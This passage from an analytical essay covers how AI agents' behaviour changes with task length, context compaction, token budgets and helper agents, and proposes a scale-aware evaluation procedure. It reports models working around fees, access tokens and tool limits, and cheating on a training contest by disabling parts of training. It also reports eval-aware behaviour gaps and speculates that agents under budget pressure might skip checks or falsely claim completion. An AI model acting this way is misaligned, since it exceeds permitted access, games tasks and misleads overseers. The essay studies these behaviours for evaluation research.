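An agent can also become less effective without adopting another goal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines coherence as keeping actions consistent with a single evolving understanding of the goal and the plan. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes an experiment in which web agents succeeded at 40 to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came in a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context, but the agents mostly failed because they lost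 track of the objective and repeated unproductive actions. They had lost coherence, though nothing in that account suggests that they were pursuing another goal.

### Agents that worked around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of what agents do when something blocks them. In some cases, Claude worked around a requirement for an access token or a fee to reach data on real websites. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

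These cases fit the explanation that obstacles lead agents to cut corners. The agent did not need a new aim to bypass a fee, because the data behind the fee could help with its existing task. Anthropic made a similar point in a September report about more serious incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It said that the models had acted wrongly but had not pursued any aim beyond their assigned exercises, and that in some cases they had tried to stop the task.

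The October report does not show whether long runs made such workarounds more likely. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents Anthropic found, the number of transcripts it reviewed, and the share of runs affected. Without these figures, readers cannot calculate a rate per run or per step. To calculate a rate per obstacle, Anthropic would also have to count the times Claude met a restriction and stopped.

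Some evidence suggests that pressure itself can change what a model does. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a pattern of activity, which they labelled "desperation", that rose under pressure and made cheating more likely. If repeated failures have this effect, obstacles and changed behaviour are not fully separate explanations. An agent might behave worse late in a run because its failures have accumulated, and recover once the obstacle is gone.

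Agents may mishandle obstacles placed in a test more or less often than those they meet in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

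An agent that misunderstands the purpose of a test may break rules there that it would follow in real work. Comparing early and late obstacles within the same test reduces this problem, as long as the agent's understanding of the test's purpose doesn't change.

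## What changes when an agent has more time, money or helpers?

An agent's results can change when its resource limits change, even if the task stays the same. Companies need limits because agents can be expensive. SecurityWeek reports that one company ran up a $500 million bill for Claude in a single month because it had not limited how much its employees could use. Evaluators also set limits, to keep their tests affordable and comparable. A limit can affect an agent in four ways:

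- *It can stop a run early.* The agent may be close to a solution when its tokens run out, and the evaluator then records a failure.
- *It can change how the agent plans.* An agent that knows it has ten minutes may skip checks it would make if it had all night.
- *It can change how often the scaffold compacts.* A larger token budget lets the history outgrow the context window. A tight cost cap may also lead a developer to compact early, because a shorter context is cheaper to process.
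- *It can open or close off strategies.* With enough money, an agent can try five approaches and keep the best, or hand parts of the job to helpers.

A test with a low limit can therefore understate what a deployed agent is able to do, whether useful or harmful.

### Token budgets in cyber exercises

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how far seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 get in two simulated cyberattacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

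The success rate rose roughly log-linearly with the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, a 50% success rate would require about 650 million tokens.

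For that study, AISI and the security company Irregular ran separate sets of cyber tasks with unusually large token budgets. Both older and newer models did substantially better with the extra tokens, but the newer ones gained more and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. When the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the models solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models could not do those tasks.

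A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens agents needed with the time people needed for 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. On the fitted curves, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. One exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A fixed limit can therefore lower the success rate on longer tasks even if the agent is no more likely to make a mistake on them. METR guards against this by checking after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

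The token limit also changes the estimated time horizon, which AISI calculates for 80% success instead of 50%. For the best current models on cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress also looked faster, because newer models gained more from the higher limit. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

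A larger token budget helps with some tasks but not others. AISI found gains of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. An agent sorting someone's email has no such check, because it cannot run a program to find out whether the owner still wants a message.

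AISI's curves show the share of attempts that succeeded within a given number of tokens. They are a good guide to what happens if someone stops a run early, but not to how an agent would plan if it knew from the start that its budget was small. Such an agent might work faster and do better than the curve predicts, perhaps by skipping checks.

AISI's agents also needed compaction to work through 50 million tokens, so agents with larger budgets went through more compactions. Success rates still rose, which fits Salle and colleagues' finding that compaction does little harm to task scores. AISI did not measure whether the agents forgot any rules.

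### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent can spend a large budget on several short attempts or on one long attempt, which gives it time to find and fix mistakes. If each short attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 67% of the time. Making several attempts is useful only if someone can recognise the successful one and the failed ones do no lasting harm. For example, the owner of a mailbox cannot let an agent clean it five times and keep the best result unless the agent works on copies.

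Failed attempts matter less to an attacker. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A safety test that allows only a few attempts would probably miss it.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The invented figures below show how this cost depends on the limit.

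| Limit per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2% | $1.00 | $50 |
| $5 | 25% | $4.50 | $18 |
| $20 | 35% | $14.70 | $42 |

AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise on difficult tasks. At first, extra money turns failures into successes, but later it mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators look for the lowest point when choosing a budget, which in this example would be $5. That budget suits a company that wants the most results for its money, but an evaluator measuring what the agent can do would miss the attempts that succeed only with $20.

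### Agents and people with the same budget

METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from 2024, compared agents with human experts at several time budgets. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the experts overtook them when both had longer. Someone who had run only the two-hour test would have wrongly chosen the agents for a long project.

METR has since made a similar comparison in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR applied the metric to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR estimated that each further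 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

Six models then worked on the contest alone, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, a gain that would have cost about $3,750 in human work. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were still better value on large budgets. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end. A larger budget gives an agent more time to find such shortcuts.

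Newer models may do better. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, METR had people spend eight hours making a model-training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 randomly assigned as an assistant. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. People directed the work in both groups, so the pilot does not show whether an agent alone could now keep up with an expert over a long project. It does suggest that measurements of what an agent achieves with a given budget go out of date quickly.

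### Adding helper agents

Helpers usually change two things at once, because they bring more resources and also divide the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of dividing the work by giving teams and single agents the same total budget. They tested 260 configurations, made up of nine models and five arrangements on six benchmarks, though one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. Besides a single agent, the arrangements were:

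- *Independent:* the agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without checking them.
- *Centralised:* one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task and checks the others' work.
- *Decentralised:* the agents discuss the task with one another and try to agree.
- *Hybrid:* an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also talk to one another.

The table compares each benchmark's best and worst teams with a single agent. The team percentages are relative changes, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as a gain of about 81%.

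| Type of task | Success of a single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

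Teams made almost no difference on average across the benchmarks, but they helped when the task divided naturally into parts. In financial analysis, for example, one agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each move depends on the last. A single agent could look up the recipe, place the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary.

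Teams also used much of their budget on communication. The total budget averaged 4,800 tokens for both single agents and hybrid teams, but a single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team about 44. That left about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the team. These budgets are far smaller than AISI's, and a company that adds helpers often pays for more tokens as well. Kim and colleagues' results therefore apply to agents sharing a small budget, and teams with larger budgets might do better.

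Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a rough guide at best. In the table, a team did better than a single agent that succeeded on 63% of office tasks, while a centralised team did worse than a single agent that succeeded on only 34% of command-line tasks. The statistical term that tests this idea was also no longer significant once the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Their model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, but those came from the same six benchmarks. It was much less accurate at predicting success rates on a new kind of task.

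A trial with a few helpers may also be a poor guide to how a larger team will perform. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for teams that share a fixed budget, and it predicts about 24 turns for three agents and about 157 for ten. They based the curve on averages from small teams, so the figure for ten agents is an extrapolation. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

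### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, from records of the runs, of how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues put the amplification in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Single agents already failed 53% of the time, so even a team that always failed would fail less than twice as often. The larger amplification figures also did not help to predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

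*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit on how much a team can amplify failures. Suppose several agents each do one part of a job, their errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. A team of n agents then fails at most n times as often as one agent fails on one part. With four agents that each fail 5% of the time, the team fails 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often. If an orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, the team's failure rate falls to about 5%. This calculation supports the idea that checking matters, but it does not replicate Kim and colleagues' experiments.

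Errors can spread further when agents read one another's messages. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested this by planting an error in the instructions of a team's first agent and counting how many others adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next. In more connected teams, an agent may receive the same error from several others. If each repetition has an independent 30% chance of convincing it, three repetitions will convince it 66% of the time. The paper's model has a threshold above which a single error can spread rapidly through the team. If an evaluator tests a team just below that threshold, adding a few more connections could push the team above it.

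A user's rule can also get lost between agents. Kim and colleagues point out that agents in a team have to compress their information into short messages, much as a scaffold compresses an agent's history in compaction. Suppose an orchestrator sends one message to each of twenty helpers, and each message independently has a 98% chance of including the rule "ask before deleting". The chance that at least one helper never receives the rule is about one in three. That helper could delete emails even though the orchestrator still has the rule. Kim and colleagues measured success and errors of fact and reasoning, so their results do not show how often rules are lost this way.

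### When limits tighten after the test

An agent may have fewer resources in real use than it had in the test. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ways to control spending. Developers can set a hard limit on the number of steps, pass work between cheaper and more expensive models when a threshold is crossed, or train a controller to allocate tokens.

A cost cap is most likely to run out when the work is unusually hard. SecurityWeek estimates that an AI system uses about 1,000 tokens to classify a security alert, and possibly millions to investigate a complex incident on its own. A budget of 100 million tokens a day would cover 100,000 simple alerts, but only 20 investigations that use 5 million tokens each. A company could test the system for a quiet week without coming near the limit, then exhaust it within hours during a serious attack.

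A *rate limit* restricts how much an agent can use per minute, and helpers often share one. If the limit is 200,000 tokens a minute and each helper uses 50,000, four can work at full speed. A trial with two would run smoothly, but in a team of twenty, most would be waiting at any given moment. Some might miss a deadline or act on outdated information.

A cheaper model may behave differently even when it continues from a good model's work. The earlier experiments on compaction and goal drift showed that an agent's behaviour can depend on which model wrote its summary or the first part of its history. A company that switches to a cheaper model when money runs short therefore needs to test the switch as well as each model separately.

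Much less is known about what agents do as they run out of budget. If an agent can't see the limit, it will stop when it reaches it, perhaps after moving half the files or sending an order without recording it. If it can see the limit, it might save its work and report what remains, but it might also skip its checks or falsely claim to have finished. Pressure made an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to cheat, and a shrinking budget could have a similar effect. But some agents stop long before they have to. The two research agents described at the start left more than half of their API budgets unspent.

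Existing research on budgets may miss changes in how agents behave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that research on token budgets focuses on getting the most value from them, while security research usually assumes no token limit. An agent with a few thousand tokens left may have to choose between finishing its task and checking an email for malicious instructions. If only finished tasks counted, it would score better by skipping the check.

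### Which limits should a test use?

A test with the wrong token budget can underestimate or overestimate a model, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. An evaluator who wants to know whether criminals could misuse the model should test with at least 50 million tokens, because a criminal may be willing to pay for them. A company whose product allows 2 million tokens per job should expect the 5% success rate, and would overestimate the product's reliability sixfold if it tested with 50 million.

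A capability test therefore needs generous limits, preferably raised until the success rate stops improving. A reliability test needs the limits of real use, including the rate limits, the cheaper models and the number of helpers. Some evaluators have a third purpose, comparing models. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on some of its tests, knowing that this lowers the scores, because without it recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The resulting figure is useful for comparison but is a poor estimate of what any of the models could do with more tokens.

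A test under a generous budget can miss misconduct that would appear under a tight one, and vice versa. A generous budget gives the agent more opportunities to break a rule because it allows more steps, compactions and helpers, while a tight budget gives it more reasons to cut corners. An agent that asks permission before every deletion when it has 50 million tokens may stop asking when it has 50,000 left, and an agent that follows a rule throughout a ten-minute run may forget it in a longer one.

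## Can similarity criteria be found for agents?

No evaluator can test every combination of input size, horizon and budget that an agent might meet. With similarity criteria like those for stirred tanks, evaluators could use a short run in place of a long one. Nobody has established any for agents, so the five below are proposals.

### Five candidates and a test

| Candidate number | What it might predict |
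|---|---|
| Input length ÷ context window | Whether the scaffold has to compact |
| History length ÷ summary length (the compression ratio) | Whether a rule survives a compaction |
| Number of compactions in a run | How many rules remain by the end |
| Steps in the task ÷ steps at which the agent succeeds half the time | Whether the agent finishes |
| Budget ÷ typical cost of a success | Whether the limit ends the run before the agent can finish |

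To test a candidate criterion, an evaluator runs the agent on tasks of several sizes, plots its behaviour against the criterion's value, and checks whether the points fall on one curve. If a run of 10,000 tokens and a run of 100,000 tokens have the same criterion value and give the same result, the evaluator can ignore the difference in size. If the results differ, another variable also affects the behaviour.

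Dimensional analysis simplifies the problem less for agents than for stirrers. The stirrer's five variables involved three dimensions, which left only two dimensionless numbers to study. An agent's input, window, history, summary and rule are all lengths in tokens, so these five variables share one dimension and leave four ratios. Only experiments can show which of those ratios matter.

### Does the compression ratio predict lost rules?

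Two of the compaction studies seem to support the compression ratio as a similarity criterion. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries hardly grew with the history, so gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt compressed 10,000 tokens of an agent's work by a factor of 19 and 100,000 tokens by a factor of 159. The best retention rate in these tests fell from about 90% to 36%. Chen raised the ratio by cutting the limit on summaries from 300 words to 15, which lowered retention from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%.

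If Chen's histories were about 4,000 tokens long, the shorter limit raised the ratio from about 10 to 200. Retention would then generally fall as the ratio rises, with rates of 88%, 90%, 36% and 23%.

This agreement does not hold for other kinds of history. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120b compressed research histories by a factor of about 221 and ordinary chats by about 212, but it kept 20% of the rules in the research histories and none in the chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that the chats were harder because they had many more turns and jumped between topics.

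Wang and colleagues' results for rules at different positions allow a sharper test. The distances in the table are estimates because the researchers chose the positions by counting the user's messages, not tokens.

| Position of the rule | History length | Compression ratio | Tokens between the rule and the summary request | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 100,000 | 159 | about 100,000 | 36% |
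| Middle message | 100,000 | 159 | about 50,000 | 57% |
| Last message | 100,000 | 159 | few | 80% |
| First message | 50,000 | 81 | about 50,000 | 59% |
| Middle message | 50,000 | 81 | about 25,000 | 70% |
| Last message | 50,000 | 81 | few | 81% |

The compression ratio alone cannot explain why retention varied with position. Distance from the summary request fits these figures better. The model kept 57% of rules in the middle of the long history and 59% of rules at the start of the short one, although the compression ratio was twice as high in the long history. Both positions were about 50,000 tokens from the request.

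Distance in tokens has units, as power per volume does. To make it dimensionless, an evaluator would have to divide it by a length specific to the model, such as the distance at which the model keeps half the rules. For gpt-oss-120b in this test, that distance is between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

Distance cannot explain Chen's result, because Chen changed the length of the summary without changing the history. So at least two numbers seem to matter, distance and summary length, and neither accounts for which model writes the summary. In one of Chen's experiments, agents broke the rule in 7 to 13% of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries and in 33 to 93% when DeepSeek's model did. The scaffold matters too. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in Chen's main test, but did so 70% of the time when Chen used LangMem, a ready-made component for managing an agent's memory.

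### A small test cannot match every ratio

Suppose a job produces a million tokens of history, and the scaffold compacts every 200,000 tokens into a 600-token summary. An evaluator who wants to imitate the job with a tenth of the text can keep the same number of compactions by compacting every 20,000 tokens, and the same compression ratio by limiting each summary to 60 tokens.

The user's rule stays the same length, though. A 20-token rule takes up a thirtieth of the long summary but a third of the short one, so the agent may drop it more often in the small test than in the real job. But a rule in the first message is easier to keep in the small test, because it is only 20,000 tokens from the first summary request instead of 200,000. These two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

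The designer of a stirred tank has the same difficulty, because matching the Reynolds number and matching the Damköhler number require different stirring speeds. An evaluator of agents also has to settle for partial similarity but, unlike the designer, doesn't know which number matters most.

### Do the share of the window and the number of compactions predict scores?

Salle and colleagues forced compaction at the same token counts in models with different context windows, so their results can test two more of the candidates. A threshold of 160,000 tokens is 40% of GPT-5.3-Codex's window but about 15% of GPT-5.4's.

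The share of the context window filled before compaction relates differently to score in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. On a benchmark of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when it compacted at 40% of its window and about 0.60 when it compacted at 65% or later. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.6 even when it compacted at 36% or earlier.

The number of compactions is no better as a similarity criterion. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores declined from about eight compactions onward, and its runs with 16 or more scored roughly 0.10 below the average for their task. GPT-5.4's scores did not decline, even in runs with 16 or more compactions.

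The number of missing rules appears to follow a curve, rising from about one of the three at the first compaction to 2.65 at the thirtieth, but this curve combines several models. The models that lost the most rules also compacted most often. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. The later points therefore come mainly from models that lose more rules, which would make the curve rise even if no model got worse during a run. An evaluator testing a candidate number should plot each model separately before combining them.

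Some property of the model is therefore missing from the list. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries and more easily work out where they are in the task afterwards, or that models with million-token windows may have had more training in continuing from a summary. Their experiments cannot separate these explanations.

The task matters too. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores did not depend on the threshold when it was rebuilding programs, where almost all its progress was in files. Salle and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on a test whose answers depend on almost every line of the input. These results suggest a sixth candidate, the share of still-needed information that an agent can find again after a compaction. That share is close to 1 for a program saved on disk and 0 for a rule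 that exists only in the conversation.

### What measures the size of a task?

The fourth candidate requires a measure of task length, which should exclude the agent's detours. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If an evaluator plotted success against the steps taken, length would appear to cause failure, even though failures had added some of the steps.

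*InteractiveWorld* (2026) measures a task's length by counting the actions in the best available reference solution. It then expresses that length as a ratio by comparing the task only with others in the same family. Across 120 tasks and eight models, the success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest. The longest tasks may also have been harder in other ways, so this does not prove that length caused the difference.

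The right measure of a task's size may not be obvious. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), models rewrote a text line by line, replacing certain words according to a set of rules. The odds that a model lost the text rose with the text's length to the power of 3.5, so doubling the length multiplied them by about 11. The odds also rose steeply once more than one word in 16 needed replacing. The number of rules, an obvious measure of the task's size, made no difference at a given length and density of replacements.

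Song and Cai use two other measures: the number of things an agent must track and how strongly those things depend on one another. Success dropped sharply at a certain level of complexity, but that level differed between models, and the boundary had a different shape in each environment. Even with a good measure of size, an evaluator would have to locate the drop separately for each model and kind of task.

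METR's answer is to use the time a human expert needs. Nguyen and Fithian's paper of October 2026 contains what amounts to a test of the fourth candidate, with human time in place of steps. They began with a version of METR's formula in which success falls with task length at the same rate for every model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = −β log₂(t / T)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, T is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the same for all models. P depends only on the ratio t/T, so all 26 models share one curve. On 11 of 12 measures, this version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's original formula, which gives each model its own slope.

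Equal ratios of task length to model horizon did not always mean equal difficulty, because difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Suppose a model with a 3-minute horizon attempts a 30-minute task, and one with a 30-minute horizon attempts a 5-hour task. The ratio is 10 in both cases, so if the odds of success halve with each doubling of length, the formula gives both models a 9% chance. But the first model should succeed nearly half the time, because its task is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one, which it completes half the time.

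Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve corrects for this. It improved the average score on all 12 measures, with the largest gains for models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. But the correction requires results from tasks of every length, and the longest task in the suite takes a person about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could rise faster or level off again beyond that point.

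Task length also leaves much of the variation in outcomes unexplained, as GPT-5's results on tasks of similar length suggested. If the shared curve gave the true chance of success on every task, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but in the data they did so 83% of the time. Estimates of the horizon are also uncertain. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

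Human time is less useful for some other kinds of work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but human time only partly predicted their success. Of the tasks that a skilled person finishes in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents, partly because agents had trouble reading the screen and operating the programs. Nguyen and Fithian cite other studies that found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding and in a broad range of paid work.

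The fifth candidate, the token budget divided by the number of tokens a success typically takes, has been tested the least. The AI Security Institute found that longer tasks need more tokens, so the budget would have to grow with the task to keep the ratio constant. But nobody can calculate the ratio for a task the agent has never completed, and those are often the tasks whose results an evaluator most wants to predict.

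### The closest success in machine learning

Machine learning has one well-known method for carrying results from small systems to large ones, maximal update parametrisation, but it applies to training networks, not running agents. Before training, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's weights. Trying many settings on a large network takes too much compute, but settings that work on a small network often fail on a large one. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the network's width, the number of units in a layer, grew from 256 to 8,192.

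The best learning rate changes with a network's width because each unit adds up signals from every unit in the previous layer. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative signals mostly cancel, and the sum of n signals grows only as √n. Training then changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of those changes add up and grow as n. If a layer becomes 32 times wider, the random sum grows about 5.7 times, while the effect of the coordinated changes grows 32 times. A learning rate that suits the narrow network can therefore change the wide one far too much.

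Maximal update parametrisation multiplies the initial weights and the learning rate of each type of layer by a suitable power of the width. A training step then changes the units' outputs by about the same amount at any width. The developer tunes the remaining factor, which does not depend on width, much as the power number does not depend on tank size. Developers used this method to tune a network of 40 million parameters and applied the settings to one of 6.7 billion. The larger network outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took only 7% as much compute as training it.

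The method also resembles similarity theory in that it works only if developers rescale every setting that matters. If they correct the learning rate but leave the initial weights on the old scale, wide networks still perform worse than they should.

Later research has narrowed the claim. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that the method's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in practical cases such as language models. For the rest of training, the stability comes from weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. Researchers disagree on how weight decay should change with scale. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three conflicting rules and notes that they also contradict the observation that larger models benefit from more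 weight decay.

Longer training has been harder to handle than greater width. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls it a major challenge, because longer training changes the mathematical problem that determines the best learning rate. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports a rule that worked for longer training, but predicts that it will fail when each training step uses a very large batch of data.

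This is only partly encouraging for agents. The researchers could write down every operation in the network and work out what happens as the width grows. Developers also use their method to choose settings for a large network, which is easier than predicting how an agent will behave in a long job. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by assigning units to quantities inside a network and checking that each operation combines them consistently. The resulting settings carried over to networks up to six times as deep, but this work too concerns the network's internal arithmetic, not an agent's behaviour.

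### Objections to the comparison

Agents have no governing equations, but dimensional analysis does not need them, as drug makers showed with wet granulation. Software can now search for dimensionless numbers in data. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) combines a language model with numerical tools to do this. The system looks for the combination of variables that gives the most information about the outcome. It also checks whether different parts of the data need different combinations, which would indicate a regime change. In tests on ten physical systems, it recovered established scaling laws.

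One of those systems was a conducting fluid flowing through a magnetic field. Given six variables and 483 simulated flows, the software found a single number that predicted the fluid's speed. The strength of the magnetic field and the fluid's electrical resistivity made almost no difference within the range of the data, so the software dropped both.

The same step could mislead someone evaluating agents. If every run in the data were too short to trigger compaction, the compaction threshold would have no effect on the results, and the software would drop it. These methods therefore need data from both sides of a regime change, so someone must first run the large task or force the change in a small one.

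They also need a lot of data. The physical examples used 90 to 483 measurements, while Salle and colleagues could afford only two runs for each task and setting. Single compactions are a more practical place to start. Wang and colleagues tested most of their compaction methods 750 times on each kind of history, and their smaller experiment with GPT-5.4-mini cost about $800.

*Nobody has a complete list of the variables.* This problem is more serious, because software can only choose among the variables people give it. Engineers have often worked with incomplete lists too, and they find the gaps by predicting how a larger system will behave and then measuring it. An evaluator can do the same by fitting a curve to small and medium runs and checking it against large runs left out of the fit. A failed prediction would show that something is missing, as it did for the share of the window. A successful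 prediction would support the curve only up to the largest size tested.

Developers replace models every few months. A new model resembles a new liquid, for which an engineer would remeasure the viscosity and reuse the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian's results give this approach some support, because one slope worked well for 26 models released over several years, even though their horizons differed enormously. Salle and colleagues' results count against it. Frequent compaction lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's scores but not GPT-5.4's, so the shape of the curve changed as well as its position. An evaluator would have to test a new model at several task sizes before reusing an old curve, and a new scaffold would need the same check.

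*An agent may notice that it is in a test.* Hsu and Arnesen found that agents changed their conduct substantially when they learned what an evaluation was measuring, whereas a liquid behaves the same way in a pilot plant as in a factory. A scaled-down task may also look artificial, for example if it limits summaries to 60 tokens. Evaluators can reduce the problem by making the small and large versions equally realistic, but this may not be enough if a longer run gives the agent more clues. Runs of every size might then fall on one curve that does not describe the agent's behaviour in real use, and only records of real use could reveal the difference.

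## How should an evaluation vary size before deployment?

An evaluation has to include some large tasks, because nobody can yet calculate how an agent will behave on a large task from its behaviour on a small one. It needs fewer of them if the evaluator knows the task sizes at which the agent's situation changes, such as the size that triggers the first compaction, and concentrates the runs at those sizes.

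### The procedure

1. *Describe the sizes in use.* Write down the expected and the largest plausible input, number of dependent steps and resource limits.
2. *List the thresholds in the scaffold.* These include the compaction trigger, the number of items a tool returns at once, the caps on steps and spending, and any point at which the scaffold switches to another model.
3. *Test below, at and above each threshold.*
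4. *Vary input, horizon and limits separately, then together.*
5. *Record success and rule-keeping separately.*
6. *State the tested range* alongside the results.
7. *Retest* when the model, the scaffold or the limits change.

For the second step, the evaluator should measure the thresholds as well as look them up. The documentation for GPT-5.4-mini gives a context window of 400,000 tokens, but the service rejected Wang and colleagues' inputs of about 300,000 tokens as too long. It also rejected some of about 250,000, so they settled on 220,000.

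Some thresholds lie outside the scaffold. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe how OpenClaw agents kept storing large email attachments until the mail server stopped working. Each attachment was harmless by itself, so a short test would not have revealed the problem.

### A mailbox of 5,000 emails

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that suggests which emails to delete and waits for the user's approval. The model's context window is 200,000 tokens, the scaffold compacts at 160,000, and an average email is 500 tokens long. The system prompt, tool descriptions and latest summary take up 5,000 tokens, which leaves room for 310 emails between compactions. The company expects mailboxes of about 5,000 emails and thinks the largest might hold 20,000.

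| Emails | Compactions | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Whether the agent understands the task and the rule |
| 300 | 0 | Whether it follows the rule when the context is nearly full |
| 310 | 1, just as the mail runs out | Whether it can still list its suggestions after a compaction |
| 340 | 1 | Whether it keeps to the rule when it goes on working after a compaction |
| 1,600 | 5 | Whether losses build up |
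| 5,000 | 16 | What happens at the expected size |
| 20,000 | 64 | What happens at the largest plausible size |

The number of compactions can greatly affect whether the rule stays in the context. If each compaction independently has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the rule is still there at the end of 95% of runs with 340 emails, 77% with 1,600, 44% with 5,000 and 4% with 20,000.

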